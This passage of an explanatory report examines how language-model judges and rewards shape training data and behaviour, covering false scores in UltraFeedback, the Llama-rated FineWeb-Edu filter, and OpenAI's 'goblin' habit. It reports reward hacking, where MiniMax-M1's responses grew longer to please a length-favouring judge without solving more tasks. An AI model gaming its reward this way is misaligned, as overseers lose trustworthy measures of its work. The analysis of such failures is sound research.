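In November 2023, staff at Argilla, a company that makes software for reviewing training data, sorted the preferred responses by score and read those at the top. Many responses with a score of 10 had very negative critiques. *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (dvsrepo, 2023) reports that responses that deserved a score of 1 or less had received a 10 or another high score. GPT-4's critiques described these responses as bad, so the fault probably lay in the code that read or stored its scores. A human check of GPT-4's judgment could easily miss such a fault. A false 10 can make the worst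 of four responses the preferred one during training.

Argilla's staff used a small sentiment classifier to look for responses with a score of 10 and a negative critique. It flagged about 1,800 responses, or nearly 3% of the prompts if each belongs to a different prompt. The true number of false scores is uncertain because the classifier made mistakes. For example, it was 99% confident that one critique was positive, although the critique described the response as ignoring the instruction and containing no output.

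In the model card for Argilla's chatbot Notus, dvilasuero puts the number of problematic examples at about 2,000 and reports the same mismatch in the training data of Zephyr, a chatbot released by the AI company Hugging Face. Argilla trained Notus on the average of GPT-4's four separate ratings instead of the overall score, and Notus beat Zephyr on AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark.

That result does not measure the damage from the false scores. Switching to the average rating changed the preferred response for about half of the prompts, far more than the roughly 3% that Argilla had flagged. Most of the changes must therefore have come from other differences between GPT-4's two sets of scores. Argilla left open which set would work better after correction.

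False scores of 10 may also have affected Cui and colleagues' experiments. They trained reward models on a mixture of UltraFeedback and human preference data, then tested them on four sets of human preferences. Average accuracy was 71.0% with GPT-4's separate ratings and 69.9% with its overall scores. On questions from WebGPT, which was not in the training data, accuracy was 65.2% and 62.0%. Cui and colleagues suggest that separate ratings are more precise, and that GPT-4 scores more consistently when it sees all four responses at once. The false scores could also explain part of the difference, if the training data in these experiments contained them.

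*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) still found UltraFeedback the best overall of the preference datasets it compared. Student models did about equally well whether the responses came from the strongest, middle or weakest models in the pool, which suggests that GPT-4's choices mattered more than the quality of the responses.

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that an independent reward model agreed with about 75% of UltraFeedback's orderings. The remaining 25% is not an error rate, because the reward model also makes mistakes and GPT-4 often gave both responses the same score. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that labelling a single response as preferred hides conflicts between values. When one response is more helpful and the other safer, the label has to favour one value, and a student trained on many such labels learns to treat that choice as a difference in quality.

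Researchers still use both the UltraFeedback dataset and its scoring prompt. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) trains on the dataset and uses the prompt's 1-to-10 scale to evaluate the results, so a bias in the prompt could affect both training and evaluation.

### A web filter trained on Llama's ratings

A language model can also influence a student much earlier, by helping to choose its pretraining text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how Hugging Face selected educational pages from FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens of web text. Rating every page with a large model would have taken a great deal of compute, so the developers used one to train a classifier that needs much less.

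FineWeb's developers had Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate 460,000 random pages for educational quality from 0 to 5, adding points for each criterion that a page met. They prompted it to focus on school-level knowledge because it might otherwise have favoured highly technical pages. They then trained a linear regression on 410,000 of the rated pages, keeping 50,000 for validation, to predict the ratings from each page's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. They used this regression to rate all of FineWeb and kept the pages with a rounded score of at least 3. These pages became FineWeb-Edu, which has 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the original.

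On the validation pages, the classifier had an F1 of 82% for separating pages above and below the threshold. This score measures agreement with Llama's ratings rather than human ones, so the classifier is counted as correct when it repeats Llama's mistakes.

The classifier may also correct some of Llama's mistakes, because it is a linear regression on fixed embeddings, which closely matches the setting of Charikar and colleagues' theorem. But without a set of true ratings, nobody can verify that the theorem's conditions hold. The pages Llama rated also came from a single crawl of the web, while the classifier was applied to pages from 96 crawls.

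Training results are better evidence for the filter because they do not depend on Llama's ratings of the data. The developers trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each collection. Accuracy on the academic questions in MMLU rose from 33% with FineWeb to 37% with FineWeb-Edu, and on the science questions in ARC from 46% to 57%. The developers had chosen the threshold partly for its results on knowledge and reasoning tests, so these gains may slightly overstate the benefit on other tasks.

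The filter also raised the share of text about education, history and politics, and lowered the share about business, entertainment and travel. Compared with models trained on FineWeb, models trained on FineWeb-Edu were better at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers, but generally worse at predicting ordinary web pages, Reddit posts and tweets in African American English. Some of this follows from selecting for education, so whether it counts as an error depends on what the developer wants the model to do.

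Llama's preferences can then influence models whose developers never used Llama to judge data. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), for example, lists FineWeb-Edu among the sources of an open multilingual dataset. *The FineWeb Datasets* notes that the developers of Llama 3 and Phi-3 had already used similar filters on their own unpublished pretraining data.

### Habits traced to a reward

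Detailed accounts of a faulty reward changing a commercial model are rare. They can show that a failure happened, and sometimes how large it was, but not how often such failures occur, because developers choose which ones to investigate and publish. They also can't show whether human labels would have led to the same behavior unless a second model was trained on human labels for comparison.

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report by the Chinese developer MiniMax on its reasoning model, describes a language model judge that favoured long responses when scoring them during reinforcement learning. Before training, the developers gave the judge more varied examples, added examples designed to expose its weaknesses, and changed its architecture. These measures often failed to prevent the problem once training began, as the reinforcement learning experiments would suggest. The developers therefore watched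 for responses that grew longer without solving more tasks, and recalibrated the judge as soon as they saw this.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a stranger habit in much more detail. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The habit grew with later models, and after GPT-5.4 was released, OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

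OpenAI then compared responses to the same training tasks with and without these words. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score responses higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. This was a systematic bias in the reward, not a processing error like the one in UltraFeedback. However, OpenAI does not say whether the reward came from a language model, a reward model trained on human choices or some other scorer, so the case is only indirect evidence about language models as guides.

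The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality, for which it had been rewarded. As creature words became more common in training responses with the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without it. OpenAI also found many examples containing the words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and describes a loop in which one model's rewarded responses become training examples that reinforce the habit. It did not report a run with only the reward removed, so it is unclear how much of the spread came directly from the reward and how much came through the fine-tuning data.

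In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress these mentions.
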